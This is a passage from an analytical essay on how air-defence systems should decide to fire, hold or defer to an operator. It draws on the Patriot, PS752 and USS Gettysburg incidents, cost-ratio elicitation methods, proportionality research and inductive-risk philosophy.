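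Another Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 on 2 April and killed its pilot. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put fratricides at 18 per cent of Patriot engagements in the war, which matches two of 11, with the other nine against ballistic missiles. Commanders then barred crews from using the fully automatic mode, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. This in effect changed the default from firing to waiting for a person to decide.

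#### Flight 752 in 2020

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. The unit had set up its launcher with the wrong heading, so an airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport appeared to be approaching from the southwest.

According to Iran's official account, the operator tried to reach his command first. Janes reports that the crew attempted to notify the coordination centre but that recordings indicate the centre never received the message. WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020) reports that command did not answer the notification. The difference matters to a designer because a slow headquarters and a dead radio link need different remedies. The evidence for the attempt comes from Iran's own disclosures, and a Canadian forensic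 team found in *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* that Iran had not provided enough information to establish the centre's location or exact role.

OPSGROUP's *UIA flight 752 Iran military shot down plane after chain of errors* quotes the Iranian report as saying that an operator who cannot reach the centre and receives no command to fire is "not authorised to fire". The operator who shot down flight 752 fired anyway, then fired a second missile after seeing that the first had not destroyed the aircraft, so the first shot was not his last chance to fire. Waiting would still have carried a cost if the suspected missile had been real.

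In the model, an unreliable radio makes firing early look better, which is why an operator might be tempted to ignore a rule like this. Suppose that a reply arrives in time in only half of cases, and that without one the unit fires at its last opportunity. Waiting with two opportunities left then prevents only half as many mistaken shots as it otherwise would. The threshold for firing immediately falls from 0.969 to 0.94 when M is 20, and from 0.56 to 0.38 when M is 500.

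That calculation depends on the operator's probability estimate, which was badly wrong. The forensic team reports the misalignment as 105 degrees and concludes that his immediate command should have noticed it. Flights that left the airport earlier had probably also appeared to come from the southwest, so the crew may have had a chance to notice the error. A strict default is useful here because it prevents the shot even when nobody has noticed that the estimate is wrong, provided the operator obeys it. Iran's public account blames the operator, whereas *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* also finds that command and control over the unit failed. The Canadian view is more persuasive for system design, because a rule that requires permission gives little protection if the request can be lost without anyone noticing.

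#### The *Gettysburg* in 2024

On 22 December 2024 the crew of the American cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook two F/A-18 fighters for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at them as they returned to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The cruiser hit one jet, whose two crew members ejected safely, and narrowly missed the other. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists poor joint training, crew members' failure to challenge one another and a lack of cohesion across the strike group as causes.

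The danger that night was real, as Houthi forces in Yemen had attacked the group with drones and cruise missiles shortly before, earlier than the crew expected. The *Gettysburg* also had less warning than its radar could have given. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had reduced its radar coverage so a helicopter could land, and restored it shortly before firing. A surveillance aircraft overhead had radar problems too.

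Even so, the investigation found that sailors across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The investigation called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent".

The jets' height and speed support this. The first jet's pilot said he was flying at 17,000 feet (roughly 5,200 metres) and about 300 knots (154 metres per second), according to Liberty Nation's *US Navy shooting down own fighter points to larger problem*. That is about half the speed of the slower missile in the earlier example. A shipborne radar with full coverage could in principle detect an aircraft at that height from more than 300 km away. The 84-second deadline applies to a missile that appears suddenly from behind the horizon. A crew that applied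 it to a jet already within radar view would give up time it had.

Waiting could also have revealed that the jet was friendly. Before the Navy published its findings, Eyer wrote that an operator on the ship had received a valid friendly reply from the jet before the reduction in radar coverage. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the *Gettysburg* believed all friendly aircraft had already landed and that the crew marked the jets as "unknown". A crew that thinks no friendly aircraft are flying will assign a high probability of hostility to anything in the air, and no reasonable cost assigned to fratricide will then stop it from firing. Breaking Defense (2025) adds that investigators criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology, parts of which were faulty without the watch crew's knowledge.

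Command by negation made the error harder to stop because the ship could keep firing unless a superior overruled it. After the first report of the engagement, a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", yet the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times. The investigation found that the admiral should have prevented the second missile shot, which came about a minute after the first. That left little time to understand a confused report and overrule the ship.

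### When delay stays cheap

The cost of delay rises when few chances to stop the threat remain, but good defences often provide more. In January 2024 a Houthi missile came within a nautical mile of the American destroyer *Gravely* before the ship's rapid-firing close-in gun destroyed it, as Ziezulewicz (2024) reported in *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*. Suppose that such a gun stops half of the missiles that reach it. Losing the last chance to fire an interceptor then costs 40 per cent of M instead of 80, and with M at 20 the unit should fire only if the probability that the contact is hostile is above 0.93, instead of 0.86. The gun leaves little time, though, because a missile one nautical mile away travelling at 300 metres per second arrives in about 6 seconds.

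Delay costs even less against slow targets. A drone at 50 metres per second covers only 1.5 km during a 30-second deferral. If the unit has six opportunities left, losing one costs less than 0.03 per cent of M. An airborne radar can make even a fast missile less urgent, because from 7,500 metres up it could in principle detect the sea-skimming missile about 366 km away, or 20 minutes of flight at 300 metres per second.

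Spare interceptors raise the chance that a later attempt succeeds. If the unit fires two at once and they miss independently, k rises from 0.8 to 0.96. Losing one of two opportunities then costs about 4 per cent of M, compared with 16 per cent before, but losing the last one costs more than before, at 96 per cent. A unit with plenty of interceptors can therefore wait longer, but has more reason to fire before the last opportunity passes.

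Training can lead crews to overlook this slack. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports, quoting an Army briefing, that Patriot control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had atrophied. A crew that always fires at the first chance treats it as the last. With M at 20, it uses a threshold of 0.862 when the correct one for three opportunities is 0.994. If an aircraft has a 0.9 probability of being hostile, firing at once carries an expected loss of 10 from fratricide, whereas deferring carries an expected loss of about 0.6 from the lost opportunity.

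Firing early had advantages in 2003. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board accepted that a largely automatic system would be necessary against heavy missile attacks, but objected to using one in a sky full of friendly aircraft and recommended giving operators more control. Patriot may face heavy missile attacks and crowded friendly skies at the same time in a future war, so the deferral cost should depend on the type of object and the number of chances left to engage it, rather than being set once for the whole battery.

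## Asking commanders and experts for the cost ratios

The costs of 100, 20 and 2 are illustrative. There appears to be no published study in which military officers supplied the costs for an abstention rule. Ralston chose his costs arbitrarily, and Bodenmüller's loss table contains symbols instead of numbers. But decision analysts and computer scientists have several ways of measuring how much worse people think one outcome is than another, and a designer can adapt them to air defence.

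These methods all produce ratios, which are enough to set the threshold. Laidlaw and Russell (2021) prove in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that a cost table with two actions and two identities reduces to a single number. For engaging and holding fire, this number is F/(F + M). With F at 100 and M at 20, it is 0.83, the threshold that applied when no operator was available. A commander therefore only has to compare losing a friendly aircraft with missing a hostile one, without saying what the friendly aircraft is worth.

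A session with commanders and other experts could run in this order:

1. The facilitator fixes the scenario and the asset that the unit is defending.
2. The group agrees what each outcome includes.
3. Each participant gives ratios privately, using at least two methods.
4. The facilitator checks each person's answers against one another.
5. The facilitator shows which thresholds and decisions follow from the answers.
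6. Participants revise any answers they no longer accept.
7. The facilitator records the final answers, the reasons for them and any remaining disagreement.

### Fixing the scenario and the outcomes

American commands already hold meetings that resemble the first part of this process. Air University's *Turning Expert Assessments into High Quality Empirical Data* describes small groups of experts who give individual and collective opinions on future risks to a command's programmes. The assessments go to a headquarters where commands compete for limited money, so participants have a reason to overstate the risks to their own programme. Asking people to set costs for an abstention rule invites a similar bias. A battery commander personally bears the loss from a missed threat, while a mistaken shot harms the pilots overhead. Both should take part, along with someone responsible for civilian air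 traffic.

The scenario has to be specific. For example, it could describe a destroyer with 300 people on board that detects one unidentified aircraft in an area that allied fighters and airliners both use, and has no other defence behind its interceptors. In the earlier example, the figure for a missed threat rose from 20 to 500 when the target became a crewed ship. If one participant imagines a drone over a supply dump and another imagines a missile heading for the destroyer, their ratios could therefore differ by a factor of 25 without any disagreement between them.

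Past incidents make good scenarios if the participants don't know the outcomes. Broude and Levy (2019) note in *Outcome Bias and Expertise* that international humanitarian law requires investigators to consider only the information available when a commander made a decision. The facilitator can apply the same rule by showing participants the radar picture but not the result.

The group then has to agree on what each outcome includes. If one officer includes the hesitation that follows a fratricide and another counts only the aircraft and its crew, their answers will differ even if they share the same values. An analyst who later adds the cost of hesitation to both answers will count it twice for the first officer.

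### Direct ratios

The simplest question to ask is "In this scenario, how many missed hostile aircraft would be as bad as shooting down one friendly aircraft?" An answer of 5 means F is five times M.

The direct question takes a minute and needs no explanation, but it doesn't connect the number to a decision, so people may just choose a round figure. In *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018) avoid asking for absolute ratings because people often give inaccurate ones. A facilitator who uses the direct question can at least approach the answer from both sides, by asking whether one missed aircraft would be as bad, then 50, then two, then 20, so that no single starting number has all the influence.

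### Indifference probabilities

A second method is to ask about a decision under doubt: "Imagine 100 aircraft that look exactly like this one. You must engage all of them or none, with nobody to ask and no time for more evidence. How many would have to be hostile for the two choices to be equally bad?"

Let q be the answer as a proportion, called the indifference probability. At q, engaging and holding fire have the same expected cost, so (1 − q) × F = q × M, which gives:

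F/M = q/(1 − q)

Someone who answers 95 is saying that shooting down 5 non-hostile aircraft is as bad as letting 95 hostile ones through, so they consider one wrongful engagement 19 times as bad as one miss.

| Indifference probability | A wrongful engagement equals this many misses |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.98 | 49 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

The main weakness is at high probabilities. Moving from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the cost ratio, but few people have a clear sense of the difference between the two. For high answers, asking how many of 1,000 aircraft could be friendly works better.

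The answer is also easy to misread if the participant assumes that referral is possible. An officer whose costs are 100, 20 and 2 would then engage only above 0.98, and the formula would convert that answer to a ratio of 49 instead of 5. The question therefore has to rule out referral explicitly.

Ignoring the chance that a missile misses causes a smaller error. If a shot succeeds with probability k, engaging a hostile aircraft prevents only part of the loss on average, and the formula becomes F/M = k × q/(1 − q). If k is 0.8 and this is the last chance to fire, the same officer's indifference probability is 0.862. The uncorrected formula then gives a ratio of about 6.2, and the corrected one gives 5.

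### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, people compare all the outcomes at once by judging how much it would be worth to prevent each one. A facilitator might say: "Next month, one airliner will be shot down, one friendly aircraft will be shot down, one hostile aircraft will be missed and ten cases will be needlessly referred to the operator. You can prevent one of these four outcomes. Which would you choose? If preventing it is worth 100 points, how many points is preventing each of the others worth?"

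Suppose an officer gives 100 points to the airliner, 50 to the friendly aircraft, 10 to the missed hostile aircraft and 10 to the ten referrals together, so that one referral is worth 1 point. Doubling the points for the three aircraft and the single referral gives 200, 100, 20 and 2, which are the illustrative costs with civilians included.

This method is useful when there are many kinds of outcome, but people may respond to the name of an outcome and ignore its size. The facilitator can test for this by repeating the question with 20 referrals. If the officer still gives them 10 points, the facilitator can't use that figure to calculate a cost per referral. The 100-point scale is also awkward for very small costs, so the facilitator should group minor outcomes into larger bundles.

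### Choosing between two systems

Many officers will find it easier to choose between two pieces of equipment than to put a number on a death. Hiranandani and colleagues use such comparisons in a method they call metric elicitation. A practitioner sees how many correct and incorrect answers two classifiers gave and says which classifier is better. Repeated choices gradually reveal the costs behind them. In their example, a doctor compares systems that diagnose cancer.

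For air defence, the facilitator could show results for four systems tested on the same 1,000 aircraft and ask: "Which of these two would you rather have on your ship?"

| System | Friends engaged | Hostiles missed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 30 |
| B | 3 | 21 |
| C | 4 | 15 |
| D | 6 | 7 |

Compared with A, system C engages two more friends and misses 15 fewer hostiles. An officer who prefers C must think that a fratricide is less than 7.5 times as bad as a miss. If the officer also prefers C to D, which engages two more friends and misses eight fewer hostiles than C, the ratio must be more than 4. Choosing C over B lowers the upper limit to 6, so the three answers together put the ratio between 4 and 6.

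This is a binary search, in which each question cuts the remaining range roughly in half. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the precision required, and that the method still works when some answers are noisy. They also restrict the comparisons to error counts that some classifier could achieve.

Laidlaw and Russell doubt that people can judge such comparisons well in the abstract. They cite the description–experience gap, the tendency to choose differently after reading about risks than after experiencing them. An officer may see "4 friends engaged" as a statistic and never think about four crews. A comparison involving friends and hostiles also gives only one ratio, so civilians and referrals each need their own series of questions.

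### Inferring costs from past decisions

Inverse decision theory avoids hypothetical questions by using decisions that someone has already made. An analyst estimates the probability of hostility in each case and finds the point where the decisions switch from holding fire to engaging. If a crew held fire at probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and engaged at 0.85 and 0.9, its indifference probability lies between 0.8 and 0.85. This implies that the crew treated a wrongful engagement as between 4 and 5.7 times as bad as a missed threat.

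Laidlaw and Russell show that only decisions made under uncertainty reveal how someone weighs the costs of different errors. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whom a perfectly accurate test had cleared, so that decision doesn't reveal how someone weighs public health against freedom of movement. People with different priorities would decide differently about a traveller with symptoms and no test result. Likewise, an air-defence crew that engages only obvious attackers and ignores only obvious airliners could be assigning almost any costs to its possible errors.

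The number of decisions needed to locate the switching point depends on how often cases fall near it. If only one case in 100 has a probability between 0.80 and 0.86, an analyst would need several hundred decisions to place the switching point within that range. Laidlaw and Russell point out that observed decisions are often easier to obtain than expert answers, but in air defence the opposite is true, because few crews ever make a hundred live decisions about doubtful aircraft.

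A worse problem is that the analyst has to know what the crew believed. The *Vincennes* crew, for example, held a belief that the ship's recorded data contradicted. If an analyst used those data to put the probability of hostility at 0.1 and assumed that the captain had done the same, the decision to fire would imply that he considered missing a fighter at least nine times as bad as shooting down an airliner. Nothing suggests that he did. Laidlaw and Russell can infer the costs that some people assign to errors even when those people reason imperfectly, for example by ignoring part of the evidence, but only under assumptions about how their decisions go wrong.

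Simulator exercises solve the shortage of data, because the facilitator can stage dozens of cases near the likely switching point and state the probability in each. They also show whether officers act on the ratios they gave earlier. But nobody dies in a simulator, so a crew may accept risks there that it would refuse at sea. In both settings, decisions may reflect the rules of engagement more than the crew's own view of which outcome is worse.

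### A separate question about delay

The two-action questions don't measure the cost of deferring. The facilitator can ask directly, "How many needless referrals to the operator would you accept to prevent one fratricide?" A needless referral is one where the machine would have made the right decision by itself. With F at 100, an answer of 50 gives each referral a cost of 2, and an answer of 200 gives it a cost of 0.5, the review cost used earlier.

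The question about the cost of deferring should cover only the operator's time and attention. The analyst calculates the costs of operator errors and lost chances to fire separately, so participants who include them will set the cost of deferring too high. The facilitator should therefore tell participants to assume that the aircraft is far away and that the operator will get the answer right.

Some participants will say that they would accept any number of referrals to save a friendly crew. This sets the cost of a referral at zero, so a machine with a perfect operator would refer every aircraft it could not identify with certainty. The facilitator can present 60 such aircraft, allow only 20 reviews and ask which 40 should go without one. This usually shows participants that the operator's attention has a cost. That cost is higher during an attack than on a quiet night, so the facilitator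 needs to ask the question for both situations.

### Checking and revising the answers

Suppose an officer says that a fratricide is 5 times as bad as missing a threat and that engaging a civilian aircraft is twice as bad as a fratricide. Engaging a civilian aircraft must then be 10 times as bad as missing a threat. If the officer is asked for this third ratio directly and answers 4, the answers conflict. Because 4 is less than 5, the direct answer would also make engaging a civilian aircraft less bad than a fratricide.

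This conflict can change whether the unit should fire. If a miss has a cost of 20, the cost of engaging a civilian aircraft is 200 according to the first two answers and 80 according to the third. The earlier aircraft had a 0.985 probability of being hostile and a 0.015 probability of being an airliner. The unit should defer on it if the cost is 200, but at 80 the expected cost of engaging is only 1.2, so the unit should fire.

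Averaging 10 and 4 would only hide the inconsistency. The officer may have pictured a more damaging miss in the third question, or may never have thought about airliners and fighters together. The facilitator should show the officer all three answers and ask which one is wrong. The costs of hitting a friend, hitting a civilian, missing a threat and referring a decision have six pairwise ratios. Three suitably chosen ratios determine the rest, which leaves three to check for consistency.

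Different methods can also give conflicting ratios. An officer might give a direct ratio of 5, meaning that one fratricide is as bad as 5 missed threats, but an indifference probability of 0.95, which implies a ratio of 19. For a unit without an operator, the resulting thresholds are 0.83 and 0.95. Asking the officer whether to fire at an aircraft with a 0.9 probability of being hostile is a quick way to find out which answer is closer to the officer's view.

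Consistent costs may still have consequences that nobody wanted, so participants should see the thresholds, a set of sample decisions and the results with the unit's actual sensors. With costs of 100, 20 and 2, for example, the rule would never permit an engagement with Ralston's four sensors when nine in ten aircraft were non-hostile. An officer who objects to this may have overstated the cost of fratricide, which is a reason to revise it. But the officer may believe that the sensors are better than Ralston assumed or that more of the aircraft are hostile, which is a reason to check the probabilities rather than change the costs.

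After revision, some people will still disagree, often because they hold different values. Averaging their answers can mislead because the result depends on how the question is worded. Suppose one officer says a fratricide equals 5 misses and another says 50. The average is 27.5. If the facilitator had asked what fraction of a fratricide one miss represents, the same officers would have answered 0.2 and 0.02. Those average 0.11, which makes a fratricide equal to about 9 misses. The threshold without an operator is 0.96 with the first average and 0.90 with the second. A geometric mean gives about 16 with either wording, but it still represents neither officer. The record should keep both answers and their reasons, and name the commander who chose the final figure.

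### An experiment on acceptable civilian deaths

It is hard to say how large such disagreements might be, but one experiment on a related question gives an idea. It tested how people apply the principle of proportionality, which forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with their military value. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019) described the experiment in a Hebrew report, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*, and De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) published it in a law journal as *Unreliable Protection*.

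The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Each read about two attacks, either planned or completed, by a country defending itself against an invasion. One target was the enemy's main headquarters and the other a fairly small air base. Both were close to densely populated areas, and the country could not gain the same advantage in a less harmful way.

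People who accepted that the target was legitimate then chose one of four answers. They could say that the attack was permissible only if it endangered no civilians, that it was permissible almost regardless of how many civilians it killed, that it was permissible only if it killed no more than a number they filled in, or that they could not give a reasoned answer. The table shows the numbers people filled in, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets.

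| Group | Headquarters, median | Air base, median |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50–500) | 50 (15–100) |
| Officers | 50 (30–200) | 50 (20–100) |
| Public | 47.5 (10–100) | 40 (12–100) |

The middle half of the academics' limits for the headquarters spanned a factor of ten, and the middle half of the officers' spanned a factor of almost seven. A few enormous answers pushed the officers' mean for the headquarters above 11,000. These results include only people who gave a number. For the headquarters, that was 66 academics, 99 officers and 196 members of the public, and the numbers of academics and officers were similar for the air base.

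Statman and colleagues counted a group as agreeing if the middle half of its answers spanned a range no wider than the median answer. American academics, non-American academics, American officers and Israeli officers all failed this test for both targets. Non-American academics came closest, with a range 1.15 times the median for the headquarters. American officers were furthest off, at 5.43 times the median for the same target. Academic discipline and combat experience made no substantial difference.

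American academics and officers accepted more civilian deaths than their foreign counterparts and agreed less among themselves. This is a reason to ask officers from every country taking part in a coalition air-defence system, since a cost table based on one country's officers may not suit the others.

The experts were more sensitive to the target's value than the public was. On average, academics and officers accepted significantly more deaths for the headquarters, the more valuable target, than for the air base, but the public did not. Academics and officers also chose the two extreme answers less often, though they still didn't agree on how many deaths to accept.

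The experiment also tested whether answers were biased by the order of the two targets, by whether the attack was in the past or the future, or by first showing participants a figure of 30 deaths. Statman and colleagues conclude that academics and the public were susceptible to bias, and that there was no evidence of this in officers. The support for the first conclusion is weak, because none of the three effects was significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Varying the order of questions and not suggesting a number are still easy precautions to take in an elicitation session.

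The results suggest caution about direct numerical questions in particular. If officers' cost ratios of fratricide to misses varied as widely as their limits for the headquarters, the middle half might run from 3 to 20, and the threshold without an operator from 0.75 to 0.95. But the participants answered only once, without seeing what their answers implied or being able to revise them, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would still disagree after a full session.

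The experiment also concerned a different kind of harm. The attackers knew that civilians would die and accepted this as a side effect of destroying a real military target. In a civilian misidentification, the crew doesn't know that the aircraft is civilian, and shooting it down achieves nothing. We therefore can't use a limit of 50 deaths for a headquarters to work out how many missed threats would be as bad as shooting down an airliner. The experiment didn't cover friendly forces or the cost of delay either.

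Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor who responded to the study in the same report, attributes part of the disagreement to different estimates of the attack's military value, which the descriptions left vague. He suggests expressing that value in lives saved wherever possible, so that people compare lives with lives. He also suggests asking how many of one's own civilians an enemy could justifiably kill for a similar advantage. For air defence, the question could be: "Another country's battery has an unidentified aircraft on its radar that may be carrying your own citizens. How sure should it be before it fires?" An officer who asks for more certainty in this case than when the passengers are foreign would need to justify the difference.

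Others doubt that experts should be asked for a number. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan discussed the factor that would convert military value into permitted deaths and said that "nobody can actually say what this number should be". His colleague Amichai Cohen would focus on the precautions a force takes before an attack and on its investigations afterwards. De Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2022), in *In Bello Proportionality*, argue that experts' disagreement casts serious doubt on their ability to give practical guidance, and they turn to virtue ethics, which starts from the character of the person who decides. This may help a commander who judges each attack individually, but the designers of a machine that fires or defers at a fixed probability threshold must still choose that threshold, even if the experts never agree.

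## Why the costs are value judgments

Suppose two officers agree that an aircraft has a 0.9 probability of being hostile, and no operator is available. The first officer's costs put the threshold for firing at 0.83, so he would fire, while the second considers fratricide worse than the first does and would hold fire because his threshold is 0.95. Better sensors might change the 0.9, but they couldn't show which threshold is right.

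### How sure is sure enough

Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, used it to argue that scientists can't keep moral judgments out of their work:

1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
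3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that its probability is high enough.
4. How high is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a moral question.

Rudner argued that we would want to be very sure a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient before accepting that it doesn't, but would accept a batch of belt buckles on much weaker evidence. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that probability was high enough.

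For a unit without an operator, the threshold F/(F + M) depends only on the costs of a fratricide (F) and a missed threat (M), not on sensor data. A designer who sets a threshold without choosing these costs still implies a ratio between them. Firing whenever "hostile" is the more probable of two identities means a threshold of 0.5, which treats a fratricide and a missed threat as equally bad. A threshold of 0.95, borrowed from the 95 per cent level in statistics, treats a fratricide as 19 times as bad as a missed threat. Rudner quotes a textbook as saying that the usual statistical levels became established in practice "without any rigid theoretical justification".

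A rule can work without probabilities, but it still needs costs. The minimax rule picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. With no operator, and costs of 100 for firing wrongly and 20 for missing a threat, it always holds fire, even when an aircraft is almost certainly hostile. If missing a threat costs 500 instead, the rule always fires, even on an aircraft that is almost certainly friendly. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, calls this rule "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", but says it may suit some situations.

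Values can also enter before anyone sets a threshold. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists take inductive risks when they choose a method, classify data and interpret results. Her examples are studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. A stricter test for statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects, and only a better experiment can reduce both kinds of error.

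Engineers who build a classifier face the same choice. Suppose they have recordings of 100 aircraft with a certain radar signature, of which 80 were hostile, 10 were friendly and 10 remain unresolved. Counting the unresolved ones as hostile gives the signature a 0.9 probability of hostility, and counting them as friendly gives 0.8. Without an operator, the unit would fire in the first case and hold in the second, even with the same cost table. The Patriot criteria that classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile involved a similar choice, because broad criteria reduced the risk of missing a missile but matched more friendly aircraft.

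### Reporting only the probability

Jeffrey thinks scientists should leave moral judgments to others. His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The same probability could be high enough for a vet to use the batch on monkeys but too low for a doctor to use it on children, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis can't serve both. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because it would be too strict for every less demanding use. The scientist should therefore report the probability and let the doctor and the vet each apply their own values.

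Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, and so has again decided that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept that hypothesis than any other, but he conceded that the objection was weighty. Douglas makes the more practical objection that people who use scientific results usually never learn about the choices behind them, so they can't apply their own values to those choices. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was faulty but defends his conclusion with a more general account of how scientists report results. In air defence too, the designer of a display that shows "probably hostile" instead of 0.83 has decided which probabilities deserve that label.

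Jeffrey's advice is still good for people who build classifiers, and the likelihood-ratio form of the rule is consistent with it because it keeps sensor performance separate from costs. But a missile battery has to engage, hold or defer, and a probability of 0.9 doesn't determine which until somebody supplies the costs. In Jeffrey's example the doctor supplies them with the child in the room, whereas in air defence somebody sets them before anyone has seen the aircraft.

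### Whose lives count for how much

One of the hardest judgments is how to weigh soldiers against civilians. Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and general Amos Yadlin drew up an ethical doctrine for fighting terrorists who operate among civilians. For protection, it ranks the state's own civilians first, then uninvolved foreigners under the state's effective control, then its soldiers, and then uninvolved foreigners outside its control.

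Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, defend the soldiers' place in this order by arguing that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, and that the state must justify every danger it exposes that citizen to, particularly a conscript. They consider the risks a mission requires justified, but think it excessive to make soldiers sort terrorists from neighbours who have already been warned. They reject the claim that their doctrine allows soldiers "zero risk", because ground combat is always dangerous.

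The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer attacked the doctrine in 2009. Sloane (2014), in *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality*, recounts their thought experiment, in which Hezbollah captures an Israeli kibbutz and uses the people there as human shields. The shields might be Israeli citizens, foreign volunteers, foreign protesters or villagers Hezbollah has brought from Lebanon. Margalit and Walzer argue that Israel should accept the same risk to the shields in all four cases, and that an army should fight near foreign civilians "with the same care as if your citizens were the noncombatants".

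Kasher and Yadlin replied in The New York Review of Books that they had never ranked their soldiers' safety above that of every foreign civilian, because a state is responsible for everyone in territory it effectively controls. Margalit and Walzer answered that an attacking army doesn't control the ground it is attacking. They accepted that a state may risk soldiers to rescue its own citizens without owing foreigners the same, but held that citizenship is irrelevant when soldiers endanger civilians by attacking.

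Neither side provides numbers, and both were writing about civilians near a real target rather than mistaken shots. Their views can still be carried over to a cost table by giving each life a weight. Suppose, for illustration, that the 100 for engaging a friend consists entirely of the lives of a two-person crew, at 50 each, and that a small civil aircraft carries four foreigners. With M at 20 and no operator, the weights have these effects:

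| Weight of a foreign civilian | Cost of engaging the civil aircraft | Compared with fratricide | Fire above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a soldier's | 100 | Equal | 0.83 |
| The same as a soldier's | 200 | Twice as bad | 0.91 |
| Twice a soldier's | 400 | Four times as bad | 0.95 |

The first row follows Kasher and Yadlin's order of priority. Margalit and Walzer would accept either of the other rows, as long as the figure were the same for the state's own civilians. Kasher and Yadlin's ranking would require a higher figure if the four passengers were citizens of the defending state. Radar can't show citizenship, so a unit that adopted this ranking would need an average based on who usually flies in the area.

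The dispute matters much less for a large airliner. With 290 people on board, the cost is 14,500 if passengers and crew members count equally, and 7,250 if a passenger counts half as much. Both costs put the threshold above 0.99. Shooting down the airliner would be less bad than shooting down the fighter only if a passenger counted for less than 1/145 of a crew member.

Kasher and Yadlin's reasons are also weaker in air defence. They hold terrorists who hide among their neighbours mainly responsible for civilian deaths, and point out that the neighbours can usually leave after a warning. Passengers on a scheduled flight have had no warning and aren't sheltering anyone. Over territory that the defending state controls, their doctrine would protect foreigners as well as citizens.

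The two sides still disagree more about how much danger a crew should accept while it checks. Walzer (2016), in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, defends "some risk" to soldiers as the best guidance a philosopher can give. He adds that anyone who takes proportionality seriously must sometimes forbid the safer attack. Kasher and Yadlin object that commanders can't write consistent orders from such a vague phrase. In air defence, at least, commanders can put a number on the risk. If each shot has an 80 per cent chance of success, a ship that gives up one of its three engagement opportunities to check an object raises the chance that a real missile gets through from 0.8 to 4 per cent. A commander can then say whether that risk to the crew is acceptable.

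Sloane has three objections to Margalit and Walzer's rule. Its standard varies with how a state treats its own people, so a regime that readily sacrifices its own civilians could sacrifice foreign ones too. It conflicts with the common belief that states may favour their citizens, as a father may save his daughter before several strangers. And no army has followed it. The first objection also applies to abstention costs, because giving a state's own civilians and foreign civilians equal weight doesn't determine how high the civilian figure should be. The second is weaker for a mistaken shot, such as one that brings down an airliner, because the unit has killed the passengers, and Sloane accepts a philosopher's argument that less favouritism is permissible in killing people than in failing to save them.

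### What the law requires first

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, limits what a commander may do with such weights. Three of its rules bear on identification:

- Distinction: forces may direct attacks only at military objectives.
- Doubt: under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects that normally have a civilian use.
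- Precautions: under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one.

Article 49 applies these provisions mainly to warfare that may affect civilians on land, so customary law also matters for an aircraft in flight. A separate paragraph of Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" to spare civilians in operations at sea or in the air. None of these rules protects an allied fighter from its own side, so they restrict the cost assigned to misidentifying civilians but leave the cost of fratricide to commanders.

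The United States has not ratified the protocol. Its 2015 *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status, as the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) recounts. In July 2023 the Department of Defense revised the manual, which now describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Another article in the same series, on the "civilian presumption misnomer", notes that a footnote warns against misreading this duty.

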